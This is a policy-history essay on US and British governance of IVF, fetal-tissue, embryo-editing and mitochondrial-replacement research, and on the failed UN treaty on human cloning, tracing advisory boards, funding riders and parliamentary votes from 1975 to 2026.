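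The board had 13 members, including doctors, the philosopher Sissela Bok and the Catholic theologian Richard McCormick. A lawyer, James Gaither, was its chairman. At first it had one application to consider, from Vanderbilt University. After Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978, Joseph Califano, the health secretary, asked the board to examine the whole subject. It held hearings in eleven cities, where 179 people testified, and received more than 2,000 letters and postcards.

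The board also looked at opinion polls, including a Gallup poll in which 60 percent of Americans favored IVF. In a Harris survey of 1,501 women, 85 percent said it should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children, but 63 percent wanted to ban it as standard practice until further research had settled whether it caused birth defects. Half opposed federal funding of that research. So although IVF was fairly popular, an official who wanted to fund research on it could still expect opposition.

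In May 1979 the board concluded that IVF research was acceptable, and that the department could ethically support it, under these conditions:

- researchers follow the existing rules on human subjects;
- their main purpose is to find out whether embryo transfer is safe and effective, and they can't reasonably get the information in another way;
- the people who provide eggs and sperm know what the research is for and agree to it;
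- nobody keeps an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization;
- the public hears of any evidence that IVF produces more abnormal children than natural conception does;
- if researchers transfer embryos to women, the eggs and sperm come from lawfully married couples.

The board used "acceptable" to mean "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted" rather than "clearly ethically right", and it declined to say whether the department should fund the research, or by how much. Richard Doerflinger, a former spokesman for the American Catholic bishops, later described this wording as "a very sophisticated way of saying 'We don't know'" in the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Federal Bioethics Commissions and Bias Against the Unborn*. He has a point, but the board had done what the 1975 rule required. The department now had ethical advice, a set of conditions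 and one application to send back for scientific review.

### The lapse of 1980

The health secretary let the board's charter expire in 1980 "without explanation", according to a National Academies study from about 1989. The board had approved no specific application. The 1975 rule remained in force, although Time had expected the board's report to change things. The rule barred the department from funding an IVF project until the board had reviewed it, so without a board the department could not fund any.

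Congress had not forbidden the research, and no secretary had accepted or rejected the board's conclusions. This was what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, though unusually it left a written record.

The records don't show that anyone planned the lapse. A presidential commission on medical ethics began work in January 1980, and someone in the department may have thought a second body redundant. The commission could not carry out the reviews that the rule required, but a busy official might have missed that. The lapse could therefore have been an accident. An accident is a much less likely explanation for why it lasted until 1993, because any secretary could have ended it by appointing a dozen people.

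Officials also had plenty of reminders. In 1988 the department published a draft charter for a new board, invited comments and revised the text, but the board never met. Congress did little better with its own ethics committee, which it authorized in 1985. According to the National Academies' *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards*, appointing the 14 members took almost two and a half years. They first met in September 1988, after the deadline for their report on fetal research, and the committee expired a year later without issuing any report. The earlier National Academies study attributes the delays mainly to disagreement over abortion and the beginning of human life.

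The department appears to have avoided the issue rather than neglected it, although no official seems to have said so at the time. A low priority would explain slow progress, but not why the department drafted a charter and then failed to use it. The department also didn't need to pay for new advice, because it already had the 1979 report.

### The 1989 report

The House Committee on Government Operations' 1989 report *Infertility in America* has the subtitle "Why Is the Federal Government Ignoring a Major Health Problem". The subcommittee that prepared it, led by Ted Weiss, a New York Democrat, blamed this neglect on pressure from the anti-abortion movement. Weiss called the missing board a "Catch-22" that the department had used as an excuse to fund nothing.

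The best-known estimate of how much research the lapse prevented appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Lack of Infertility Study Funds Hit*. Florence Haseltine, who directed the population research center at NIH, estimated that scientists would submit about 100 IVF-related proposals a year if the agency could fund them. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, had reached a similar number in 1988, in a study that Weiss's subcommittee had helped to commission. Both estimates are of proposals that were never written, and NIH rejects many proposals, so the number of lost projects would have been smaller.

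The committee also reported that only 6 percent of initial IVF procedures led to the birth of a baby, and Weiss blamed such low success rates on the lack of research. Weiss may have been partly right. The National Academies study lists basic questions that scientists could not yet answer, such as how to recognize a viable embryo and how many to transfer, and attributes some of this ignorance to the lack of federal money. But natural reproduction is inefficient too. One study cited by the Ethics Advisory Board estimated that only 37 percent of fertilized human eggs survive to become living infants. The 6 percent figure is evidence that scientists had much to learn, but we can't tell from it how much more they would have learned with American grants.

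Five of the committee's 39 members dissented. They denied that objections to IVF were only religious, and said that many people saw strong scientific and philosophical reasons to think life begins at conception. They argued that respect for human life required Congress to consider whether frozen embryos had rights. They also doubted that infertility research deserved money that could go to AIDS research. These arguments addressed the merits and could have supported an open decision to refuse funds, but the department offered no arguments of its own. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that officials had not seen the report and would not comment.

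### What the clinics did meanwhile

The bar applied only to federal money, so private clinics could still offer IVF. By 1988 the United States had 169 IVF programs, according to the National Academies study. One of the oldest charged $6,700 for treatment, which insurers often refused to cover. Research continued on a smaller scale, funded by patients' fees, drug companies and university budgets. Americans spent $1 billion fighting infertility in 1987, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported, and no federal agency regulated the clinics.

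This was a poor result even for opponents of IVF. Clinics went on creating, freezing and losing embryos, and no one had to follow the conditions the board had proposed in 1979. Witnesses at the board's hearings had warned that this might happen. Some favored federal funding mainly because grants would come with rules, which they expected privately funded researchers to follow as well.

In 1992 Congress required clinics to report their success rates. By then, two medical societies had planned their own national board to monitor research on embryos and fetal tissue, because the government had set no standards. In 2004 the President's Council on Bioethics still found no uniform and enforceable system for overseeing assisted reproduction or private embryo research, according to Relias Media's *Federal ethics council releases report on ART*.

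### Fetal tissue

The government treated fetal tissue differently. NIH had funded research on tissue from aborted fetuses for decades with little controversy. Then surgeons began to transplant fetal cells into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, hoping to replace the cells the disease kills. In 1987 an NIH review panel approved a plan to try this on a patient. NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, expected controversy and asked the department to review the plan.

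In March 1988 Robert Windom, an assistant secretary in the Reagan administration, withheld approval and stopped all federal funding for transplants of tissue from induced abortions. Federal rules called for an ethics board to consider such a proposal, but there was still no board (Fletcher 1992, *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*). Windom told NIH to convene a special panel to answer ten questions. In December the panel voted 18 to 3 that federal support was acceptable public policy if safeguards kept the decision to have an abortion separate from any decision to donate tissue. A second advisory committee endorsed the report unanimously. In November 1989 Louis Sullivan, the health secretary under President George H. W. Bush, rejected the advice and extended the moratorium indefinitely.

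Officials made this decision deliberately, unlike the lapse of 1980, and defended it in public. At a House hearing in 1990, Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, asked whether thirty years of research on fetal tissue had led to more abortions. James Mason, another assistant secretary, said there was no evidence that it had, but argued that transplants would be different. A woman who was unsure about an abortion might be swayed by the thought of saving someone's life, he said, and transplants would require a constant supply of tissue, from two to four fetuses for each Parkinson's patient. Polio researchers had used lasting cell lines that came from three fetuses in all.

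Fletcher, a bioethicist who had worked at NIH, replied that nobody had studied whether the prospect of donating tissue affects women's decisions, and that Mason had assumed what he needed to prove. He also thought it inconsistent to keep funding other work that used tissue from new abortions. Both objections are good, though the lack of studies also weakens confident claims that transplants would have no effect. Fletcher's third objection was to Sullivan's point that private money could support the research, which Fletcher said made morality depend on who was paying. This objection is weaker, because a government can reasonably refuse to pay for something that it would not forbid.

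Sullivan and Mason stated their reasons, and only the word "indefinitely" was evasive. Mason testified that the department had chosen it partly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. An unnamed Public Health Service official said more directly that a permanent ban would have required formal rulemaking, with extensive public comment, and that a court might then have overturned it. By avoiding that procedure, Sullivan and Mason avoided having to respond to other people's arguments.

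### Reopening and the rider of 1996

The timing of the next change suggests that politics had kept both subjects off-limits. President Clinton took office in January 1993 and lifted the fetal-tissue moratorium almost immediately. Later that year Congress passed a law that allowed federal money for tissue transplants under certain conditions and ended the requirement that an ethics board review IVF research. No scientific discovery explains why this happened in 1993 and not in 1991. The House had passed a similar measure on fetal tissue in 1991, but without enough votes to override a veto.

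With the old obstacle gone, NIH appointed a panel in 1994 to advise it on which kinds of embryo research to fund. The panel recommended a wide range, including some experiments for which scientists would create embryos they did not intend to transfer to a womb. Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research but left the other recommendations in place.

Republicans won control of Congress that November. In 1995 the House Appropriations Committee approved a rider by Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Jay Dickey, whose name is also on the 1996 gun-research rider. The Dickey-Wicker rider, which took effect in January 1996, forbids the health department to spend money on creating human embryos for research, or on research that destroys or discards them or knowingly exposes them to more risk than the rules allow for a fetus in the womb. Congress later used the same kind of rider against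 the modification of embryos, and the original was still law in 2020.

The Dickey–Wicker rider was a decision, but one made with little debate. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* notes that the House never voted on it separately and debated the whole spending bill for one hour. CBN's *This Key Barrier to Experimenting on America's Youngest Humans*, a defense of the rider, calls it bipartisan and points out that Clinton signed it. But he signed it as part of a bill that kept much of the government running after two shutdowns, so his signature is weak evidence of his view of embryos. The committee votes are better evidence of deliberation. The Scientist reported that a subcommittee voted on June 14, apparently in 1996, to drop the ban, and that the full committee restored it on June 25.

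Scientists seeking IVF grants faced nearly the same situation in 1996 as in 1985, but officials now had a rider whose wording they could interpret. After researchers isolated embryonic stem cells in 1998, the health department's chief lawyer concluded that the ban covered embryos but not cells that came from them. As Boonstra describes, NIH then wrote guidelines and began to accept applications for stem-cell research. Officials could do nothing comparable in the 1980s, because the obstacle then was an expired charter, which gave them no wording in which to find an exception.

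### The opponents' case

In an essay for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, Doerflinger disputes the idea that politicians simply ignored good advice. He counts seven federal bodies that advised on embryo or fetal research between 1975 and 2016 and considers at least five of them heavily biased against protecting the unborn. He argues that their moral premises were so far from those of the administrations they advised that the advice was useless. He believes Congress represents the country's moral concerns better than a panel of experts does.

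Doerflinger's best example is the 1994 embryo panel, which had no member who represented the pro-life view. Drawing on a history by J. Benjamin Hurlbut, he says the chairman opened the first meeting by telling members that their job was to recommend research for funding, and that anyone who disagreed should resign. A panel like this can't settle whether the government should fund embryo research. Even *The Washington Post* called the creation of embryos for research "unconscionable".

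Doerflinger is less persuasive about the fetal-tissue panel. Ten of the 18 members in the majority signed a statement that if tissue ran short, it might be right to consider abortions performed to obtain it. He adds these ten to the three dissenters and concludes that most of the panel thought the research inseparable from the morality of abortion. But the ten were discussing a hypothetical shortage, and they had voted for safeguards that kept the decision to have an abortion separate from the decision to donate tissue.

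Still, Doerflinger is right that refusing to pay can be a moral policy. Taxpayers who regard an embryo as a person have a serious objection to financing its destruction, and an administration that agrees with them is entitled to overrule a panel. That fairly describes what Sullivan did in 1989 and what Congress did in 1996, but not what happened from 1980 to 1988. Doerflinger does not count the 1979 board among the clearly biased ones, and he says the law required it to have diverse members. If an administration had rejected the board's report on moral grounds, it would have issued a written rejection, and none exists.

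Fletcher told the Institute of Medicine conference that the government had mainly sponsored public debate about research ethics before 1980, then dismantled most of the machinery for that debate in the 1980s. He was a critic of the policy, but his charge is more accurate than the claim that Republicans suppressed the science, because the advisory board ceased to exist while Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, was president.

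### Britain

The British government appointed a committee on human fertilization and embryology in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. In its July 1984 report, the committee recommended that Parliament create an authority to license both fertility treatment and embryo research, and make it a crime to keep a research embryo alive beyond 14 days. The American board had proposed the same limit five years earlier. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos and said so in the report.

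Members of Parliament were at first hostile to embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, that would have ended almost all of it. The bill failed because its opponents used up the time available for it. That same year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which gave researchers some supervision while the government consulted. Scientists and patients campaigned for research as a way to prevent inherited disease as well as to treat infertility. Tetlock and his colleagues found that this kind of redescription could make a taboo subject easier to discuss.

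In 1990 the government gave Parliament a bill with two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and one permitting it under license. Members voted without party instructions, and the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act set up the licensing authority, which began work in 1991 and covered private clinics as well as public ones.

In a review summarized in the National Academies study, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters counted at least 85 committee statements on reproductive technology from at least 25 countries after 1979. The United States was unusual in producing an answer early and then not acting on it.

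According to the party-system explanation, moral questions become party fights mainly where parties already divide over religion. This accounts for some of the contrast, since British party leaders could let their members vote freely without giving anything up. But the absence of a party fight doesn't explain why Parliament passed a law, and the 1985 vote shows that Britain had a real dispute. Parliament didn't keep embryo research separate from abortion either, because members used the 1990 bill to set a 24-week limit on most abortions. The Blair government's support for embryo research can't explain an Act that Parliament passed seven years before Blair took office.

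The theory fits the later years in the United States better than the earlier ones. From 1988 to 1996, policy on fetal tissue and embryos largely depended on which party was in power. In 1980, however, the parties had only begun to divide over abortion, and a Democratic administration let the board lapse. Controversy made the subject unattractive to officials of both parties even before the parties regularly fought over it.

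The two countries also differed in what happened if officials did nothing. In Britain, research could continue unless Parliament stopped it, so opponents had to seek a law, and scientists came to want one as protection against another bill like Powell's. In the United States, the 1975 rule meant that federal funding stopped unless officials acted, so opponents of the funding could leave the matter alone. Supporters needed an official to appoint a new board, and anyone who did so would have had to defend it to opponents of abortion. Opponents of the research still had reason to seek laws against privately funded work, and by the early 1990s some 24 states had passed laws on research involving embryos or fetuses, many of them restrictive.

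## Embryo modification and the American regulator, 2015–2026

Under the 1975 rule on IVF, nothing happened unless a federal official acted. By contrast, a company that wants to test a drug or biological product on people in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin the trial if the agency raises no objection within 30 days. In 2001 the FDA told fertility clinics that they needed the same permission before adding genetic material to an egg or embryo by any means other than fertilization.

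In December 2015 Congress reversed that default for research in which someone creates or alters a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic modification, a change that the resulting person could pass on to children. It did this through a rider to the FDA's annual funding bill, and it has renewed the rider every year since.

### How the rider works

The fiscal 2026 version, in the U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, forbids the FDA to spend money even to acknowledge receiving an application. Any such application is "deemed to have not been received", and the trial may not start. If Congress had only cut off money for reviewing applications, the 30-day review period might have run out and a trial might have begun without anyone at the agency reading the application.

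NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes making babies from edited embryos as illegal in the United States. That is a reasonable simplification, although the rider itself creates no crime. A clinic that used an edited embryo without the FDA's permission would break drug law, and the rider prevents that permission from taking effect. The rider therefore restricts private clinics as well, unlike the old restrictions on IVF research.

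The Dickey–Wicker rider keeps federal money out of laboratory research on editing embryos, but scientists with private money can edit embryos that they don't intend to transfer to a womb, unless state law forbids it. Such research continues. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann 2026) described research in which scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

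### Where the rider came from

In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported that they had edited human embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The embryos could not have developed to birth, but the news alarmed people well outside the anti-abortion movement. In May President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, wrote that altering the human germline for clinical purposes was a line nobody should cross for the time being. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the science and ethics of the subject in June.

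The House spending bill appeared the same week. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported that the bill would stop the FDA from spending money to evaluate such products. The bill would also have required the agency to set up a committee that included religious experts to review a forthcoming Institute of Medicine report on embryos with three genetic parents. The current rider does not mention a committee.

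Obama signed the rider into law on December 18 as part of a $1.1 trillion spending bill, about two weeks after an international summit on gene editing in Washington. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, sponsored the rider. In *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, the Charlotte Lozier Institute's vice president called it the only new pro-life item in the bill and said it filled a gap left by Dickey–Wicker. The Southern Baptist Convention's policy office, the ERLC (2023), later listed the rider among the spending provisions it supported.

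Religious conservatives were not the rider's only supporters. The head of the Center for Genetics and Society, a secular watchdog group, defended it in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) for bringing the United States closer to the rules of most other developed countries. The rider was therefore not simply an extension of the abortion dispute. The Obama administration had also publicly opposed germline editing before Congress acted, so the refusal was a considered one, at least for editing. Evidence of similar consideration is much harder to find for the other technique that the rider blocked.

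### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They have a small set of genes, which children inherit from their mothers, and mutations in those genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors take the nuclear DNA out of the mother's egg, before or just after fertilization, and put it into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and no nucleus. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and a few from the donor. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable even though the procedure doesn't edit any genes.

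The FDA had been looking into the technique before the rider. Its outside advisers discussed the technique in public for two days in February 2014, and the agency then commissioned the Institute of Medicine report that the House wanted religious experts to review. The report came out in February 2016, about six weeks after Obama signed the rider. It concluded that trials could be ethical under strict conditions, and that the first ones should use only male embryos, because men don't pass on their mitochondria. The FDA answered that Congress had forbidden it to consider such trials, so the government could not use the ethical advice it had asked for, as had also happened in 1980.

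The FDA treated the rider as covering the whole technique, although a trial limited to male embryos might have fallen outside a rule about heritable changes. Advisory Board (2019) also described the rider as barring both gene-edited embryos and "three-parent" IVF.

In Britain, the fertility authority created by the 1990 Act convened a scientific panel, which reported three times between 2011 and 2014, and ran a public consultation. Catholic bishops opposed the technique, and the Church of England wanted more research first. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to permit it, again without party instructions, and the House of Lords agreed by 280 to 48. The authority licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and decides on each patient separately. British law still forbids starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose nuclear DNA has been altered. The American rider covers both this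 and the technique Parliament permitted.

The Newcastle doctors published their results in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2025. Of 22 women who began treatment, eight became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and the eighth was still pregnant. The share of mutated mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16 percent. These diseases usually appear only at much higher shares, often around 80 percent. All eight babies were healthy at birth and developing normally. One later had high blood fats and a treatable heart rhythm disturbance, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away.

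These results are encouraging but limited. Eight children are too few to reveal an uncommon harm, and the oldest was barely past two. Some of the mother's mitochondria are carried over with the nucleus, and the doctors can't yet say whether the mutated ones will become more common as the children grow up, so they are continuing to follow them. Britain took ten years from the vote to produce these results, and for part of that time critics complained that the clinic was publishing nothing.

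### The birth after treatment in Mexico

An American team led by John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, achieved the first birth. Its patients were a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. The team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico, where, Zhang said, there were no rules. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016. The team tested the boy's tissues and found the disease-causing mutation in roughly 2 to 9 percent of their mitochondrial DNA. He seemed healthy, but his parents declined further routine testing, so outsiders have learned little from his case.

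Zhang also asked the FDA for a meeting to prepare for an American trial, and the agency refused because of the rider. In August 2017 it wrote to him that such trials could not legally go ahead in the United States, that he had exported an embryo without permission, and that he should stop marketing the technique. The refusal went slightly beyond the wording of the rider, which concerns applications. Officials probably saw no point in helping someone write an application that they would have to treat as never received, though the refusal could also count as a small chilling effect.

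### The attempt to drop the rider in 2019

Soon after the first rider passed, Cohen and Adashi (2016) pointed out in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* that such a rider lapses at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress renews it. This should make Congress reconsider the subject every year, but the rider is part of a long bill that also pays for food inspection and farm programs, and the only serious attempt to remove it came in May 2019.

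Democrats had just taken over the House, and Sanford Bishop, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the FDA, left the rider out of his bill. It was a bad time to drop it, because six months earlier the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, to worldwide condemnation. On June 4 Aderholt proposed putting the rider back. Scientific American reported him as saying that there were still "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences".

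Nita Lowey, the New York Democrat who chaired the full committee, objected that the rider would deny every case regardless of its merits, but she accepted it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Bishop had been torn about the rider all along, but after hearing from colleagues came to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health law stepped in. According to Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*, the committee restored the rider by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted.

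Lowey and Bishop gave substantive reasons, so by the test of whether anyone argued the question, this was a decision. It was also an easy one, because members who voted to restore the rider did not risk appearing willing to consider edited babies. Supporters of dropping the rider said that the FDA would merely gain the power to review requests, as it does for other new treatments. But after He's announcement, an offer to consider edited babies case by case could offend people, much as the hospital manager's long deliberation did in Tetlock's experiment.

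The rider may have lasted partly because the dispute wasn't partisan, so neither party had much to gain from reopening the question. The health committees that Bishop was waiting for have produced no law on the subject.

### The rider in 2026

The House passed its fiscal 2027 spending bill, with the rider in it, on June 4, 2026. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers who follow the FDA, suggests that the provision might be a step toward tighter constraints. That seems doubtful, since the restriction is more than ten years old. The politics may have changed a little more than the restriction has. In 2019 the two parties agreed on the rider. Now the Western Caucus' *Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, a summary of the bill for House Republicans, lists the rider among the ways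 the bill supports the Trump administration.

The Senate has not passed its version. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, 2026, and the law firm Akin's briefing *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for another, which would run to March 31. Stopgap laws usually extend the previous year's funding and its conditions, so the rider is probably still in force. The Democratic majorities taking over Congress in January may revisit such riders, but this one stayed in place when Democrats controlled the House in 2019.

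### Embryo-editing companies

Private investors have meanwhile become interested in embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as startups that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. Preventive, based in San Francisco, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at countries where it might one day work, including the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York.

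Tie showed NPR around her laboratory in September. Couples with inherited diseases have donated embryos to the company. Its scientists take stem cells from the embryos and test which gene editors correct the mutation. One couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, donated three embryos and invested in the company. Nicole carries a mutation that causes growths in the bowel and a high risk of cancer, and she had most of her large intestine removed at 13. Couples usually avoid passing on such a mutation by creating several embryos through IVF and transferring one that lacks it. The Ezras had one such embryo, but the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Editing would mainly help couples like them, who produce few or no healthy embryos.

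Tie says she is moving slowly and wants enough data to persuade Congress to lift the rider. Many scientists don't trust the companies. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies' real business was improving babies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worries that they offer false hope, and that a mistake by one of them would set back the whole field.

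### Arguments for and against

The best argument for the rider is that it blocks embryo modification so that the country can debate it first. The FDA judges whether a product is safe enough to test and, later, whether it works. Its job does not include deciding whether parents should be able to alter the genes of their descendants. Because applications are confidential, without the rider a company could apply in private, satisfy the agency on safety and start a pregnancy before the public had heard of it.

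It doesn't specify what evidence or public process would be enough to end it, though, and no official is responsible for finding out.

Critics' further claim that the ban on FDA review prevents the research needed for a decision is only partly true. Scientists can still learn a lot from animals and from embryos in the laboratory. Most of them think it is too early to start pregnancies with edited embryos, so if the FDA were free to review applications, it would probably reject them for now. For editing, then, the country mainly loses a refusal from which researchers could learn what was missing. Origin instead hopes to prove its case to Congress, which is far less able than the FDA to judge laboratory results.

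The critics have a stronger case about mitochondrial replacement. Without the rider, an American trial might have begun years ago, with the FDA setting the conditions and following the children. Instead, the best human evidence comes from Newcastle, while American work has contributed the case of one boy, whose health nobody is known to be following. R. Alta Charo, a retired professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism". Zhang's trip to Mexico was a small example. Repealing the rider would give careful doctors a legal way to work in the United States, though patients whom the FDA turned down could still go abroad.

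### Discussion outside the FDA

Americans, including officials, continued to discuss the subject despite the rider. In a 2017 report on human genome editing, the National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight, and noted that the rider kept the FDA from reviewing any. In 2020 an international commission organized by the Academies and Britain's Royal Society advised that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, and that the first uses should be for serious diseases caused by a single gene. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, publicly argued for a moratorium. Further international summits took place in Hong Kong in 2018 and London in 2023.

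So the topic is off-limits only to one agency, and only for one kind of application. The rider does not stop the FDA from holding another public meeting like the one in 2014, but the agency does not seem to have held one on either technique. Fear of Congress might explain that, though the FDA also has little reason to hold a two-day meeting about applications it cannot review when it has plenty of others to work on.

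## The failed United Nations treaty on human cloning, 2001–2005

In the American disputes over embryos, officials often did not have to answer a question because a charter had expired or a funding rider was in place. At the United Nations, by contrast, governments argued publicly about cloned human embryos for more than three years. Nearly all of them wanted to ban cloning to produce children, but they never agreed on a treaty that did so.

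### One technique with two uses

To clone a person, a scientist would put the nucleus of one of that person's body cells into an egg that has no nucleus of its own. If the egg starts to divide, it becomes an embryo with almost exactly the same genes as that person. Researchers in Scotland made Dolly the sheep this way in 1996.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor transfers the embryo to a womb in the hope that a child will be born. In research cloning, which its supporters usually called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo for a few days and then remove its stem cells, which destroys it. They hoped to use these cells to study diseases and eventually grow tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

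Cloning for reproduction and cloning for research start with the same laboratory work, so a ban on reproductive cloning alone in practice only bans transferring the embryo to a womb. That suits people who worry about the health of cloned children or dislike the idea of copying a person. But to people who believe that an embryo is already a human being, such a ban allows scientists to destroy it and forbids them to let it live.

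### The Franco-German proposal

On August 7, 2001, several researchers told a meeting in Washington that they planned to clone human beings, RFE/RL reported. In a letter dated the same day, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a convention against reproductive cloning. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had declared the practice contrary to human dignity in 1997, and the Assembly had endorsed that declaration, but the declaration was not legally binding.

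France and Germany deliberately kept the proposal narrow. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 27th meeting* (2001), the German delegate, Christian Much, wanted a quick consensus that would deter irresponsible researchers. More than 40 states supported the idea by November, and in December the Assembly set up a committee to prepare for negotiations.

Signs of the eventual dispute appeared at that November meeting. The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church at the UN and can speak there but not vote, also wanted to ban reproductive cloning. But its observer called research cloning an even more serious offense, saying it creates human beings in order to destroy them.

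### Arguments over the scope of the ban

The committee held its first general debate in February 2002. The United Nations' *In opening debate on human cloning ban, some speakers urge outright prohibition* reports that the American delegate, Carolyn Willson, called a narrow ban unsound. She argued that it would "essentially authorize" creating and destroying embryos for research, and that it would be unenforceable. Once laboratories had cloned embryos, she said, it would be virtually impossible to control what anyone did with them, and nobody could detect a pregnancy that a doctor had secretly started with one.

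By October 2002 the supporters of a total ban had their own draft, which Spain introduced and the United States supported. Costa Rica later became its leading sponsor. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2002) gives Costa Rica's reasons. The country's constitutional court had held that human life begins at conception. Its delegate added that private citizens may do whatever the law does not expressly prohibit, so a ban on one kind of cloning would implicitly permit the other. He noted that the Franco-German draft mentioned only the possible regulation of other cloning and did not guarantee a ban on it.

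Jonathan Huston of Liechtenstein had already answered the claim about authorization. No international convention prohibited abortion, he said, but that did not mean anyone had authorized abortion in individual states. He was right about the law. Few countries had passed any law on cloning, so a narrow treaty would have left research cloning as legal as it was before, and any government could still have banned it at home. Costa Rica had more reason to worry about the politics. The general horror of cloned babies gave supporters of a total ban their best chance of getting other governments to negotiate, and they would probably have lost that chance once a narrow treaty was adopted.

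Willson's point about enforcement was stronger, since a laboratory that can clone embryos for research has already done much of the work needed to clone a child. But a total ban would have had little effect in countries that refused to join it, including several with advanced laboratories. In October 2004 the British delegate said his country would neither help negotiate a total ban nor sign one (United Nations, 2004). South Korea's delegate spoke of hope for hundreds of millions of patients.

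In Tetlock's terms, Britain and South Korea were redescribing a taboo trade-off as a choice between lives. Some listeners rejected this description. Nigeria's delegate later called it an inconceivable paradox to sacrifice one life to serve another. Supporters of a total ban also argued that adult stem cells could serve the same purpose, and that demand for eggs would lead to women in poor countries being exploited.

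According to Much, an "all or nothing" approach helped the wrong people. He named Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, two doctors who said that a cloned child could be born as early as 2003, and the Raelians, a sect that claimed to have pregnancies under way. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child, so the matter was less urgent than Much believed, though he could hardly have known that in 2002.

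### The one-vote postponement

In 2002 the Assembly's legal committee, in which every member state has a seat, postponed the matter for a year. In the autumn of 2003 it again considered two drafts. Costa Rica's had 45 sponsors at first, and Belgium's had 14. The Belgian draft would have required every party to ban reproductive cloning and to control other cloning through a ban, a moratorium or national regulation.

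On November 6, 2003, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to postpone the debate for two years. Iran said that the Islamic states took no side between the drafts and that more time might produce a consensus. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) reports that another 17 states were absent.

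The roll call in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, a chronology of the negotiations, shows that the vote to postpone had little to do with procedure. All 14 sponsors of the Belgian draft voted to postpone, and none of the 45 original sponsors of the Costa Rican draft did. Belgium told the committee that a vote on either text would be divisive, but it was also likely to lose. Costa Rica's draft had far more declared supporters, and CBS News' *U.N. Shelves Cloning Ban* reported that the United States had lobbied hard for a vote.

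Supporters of a total ban then prepared to force a second vote in the full Assembly. Delegates avoided the vote with a last-minute compromise that shortened the delay to one year, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN to revisit cloning in one year*. Britain said it was "profoundly disappointed" that anyone had tried to overturn the committee's decision.

### How linkage blocked the agreed part

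Linkage means making agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. It can help negotiators, because each side may give way on the matter it cares less about. In the cloning talks, both sides already agreed about reproductive cloning, so neither could offer a concession on it in exchange for one on research cloning. The delegates' statements and votes suggest the following preferences.

| Government | Preferred outcome | Second choice | Worst outcome |
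|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and others that allowed research cloning | Narrow treaty | No treaty | Total ban |
| Costa Rica and the United States | Total ban | No treaty | Narrow treaty |
| Norway | Total ban | Narrow treaty | No treaty |

If most governments had shared Norway's preferences, there would have been a treaty. Norway opposed both kinds of cloning but supported the Franco-German draft in 2002 because it wanted a quick ban on reproductive cloning and a second treaty afterward. In 2003, it voted against the postponement.

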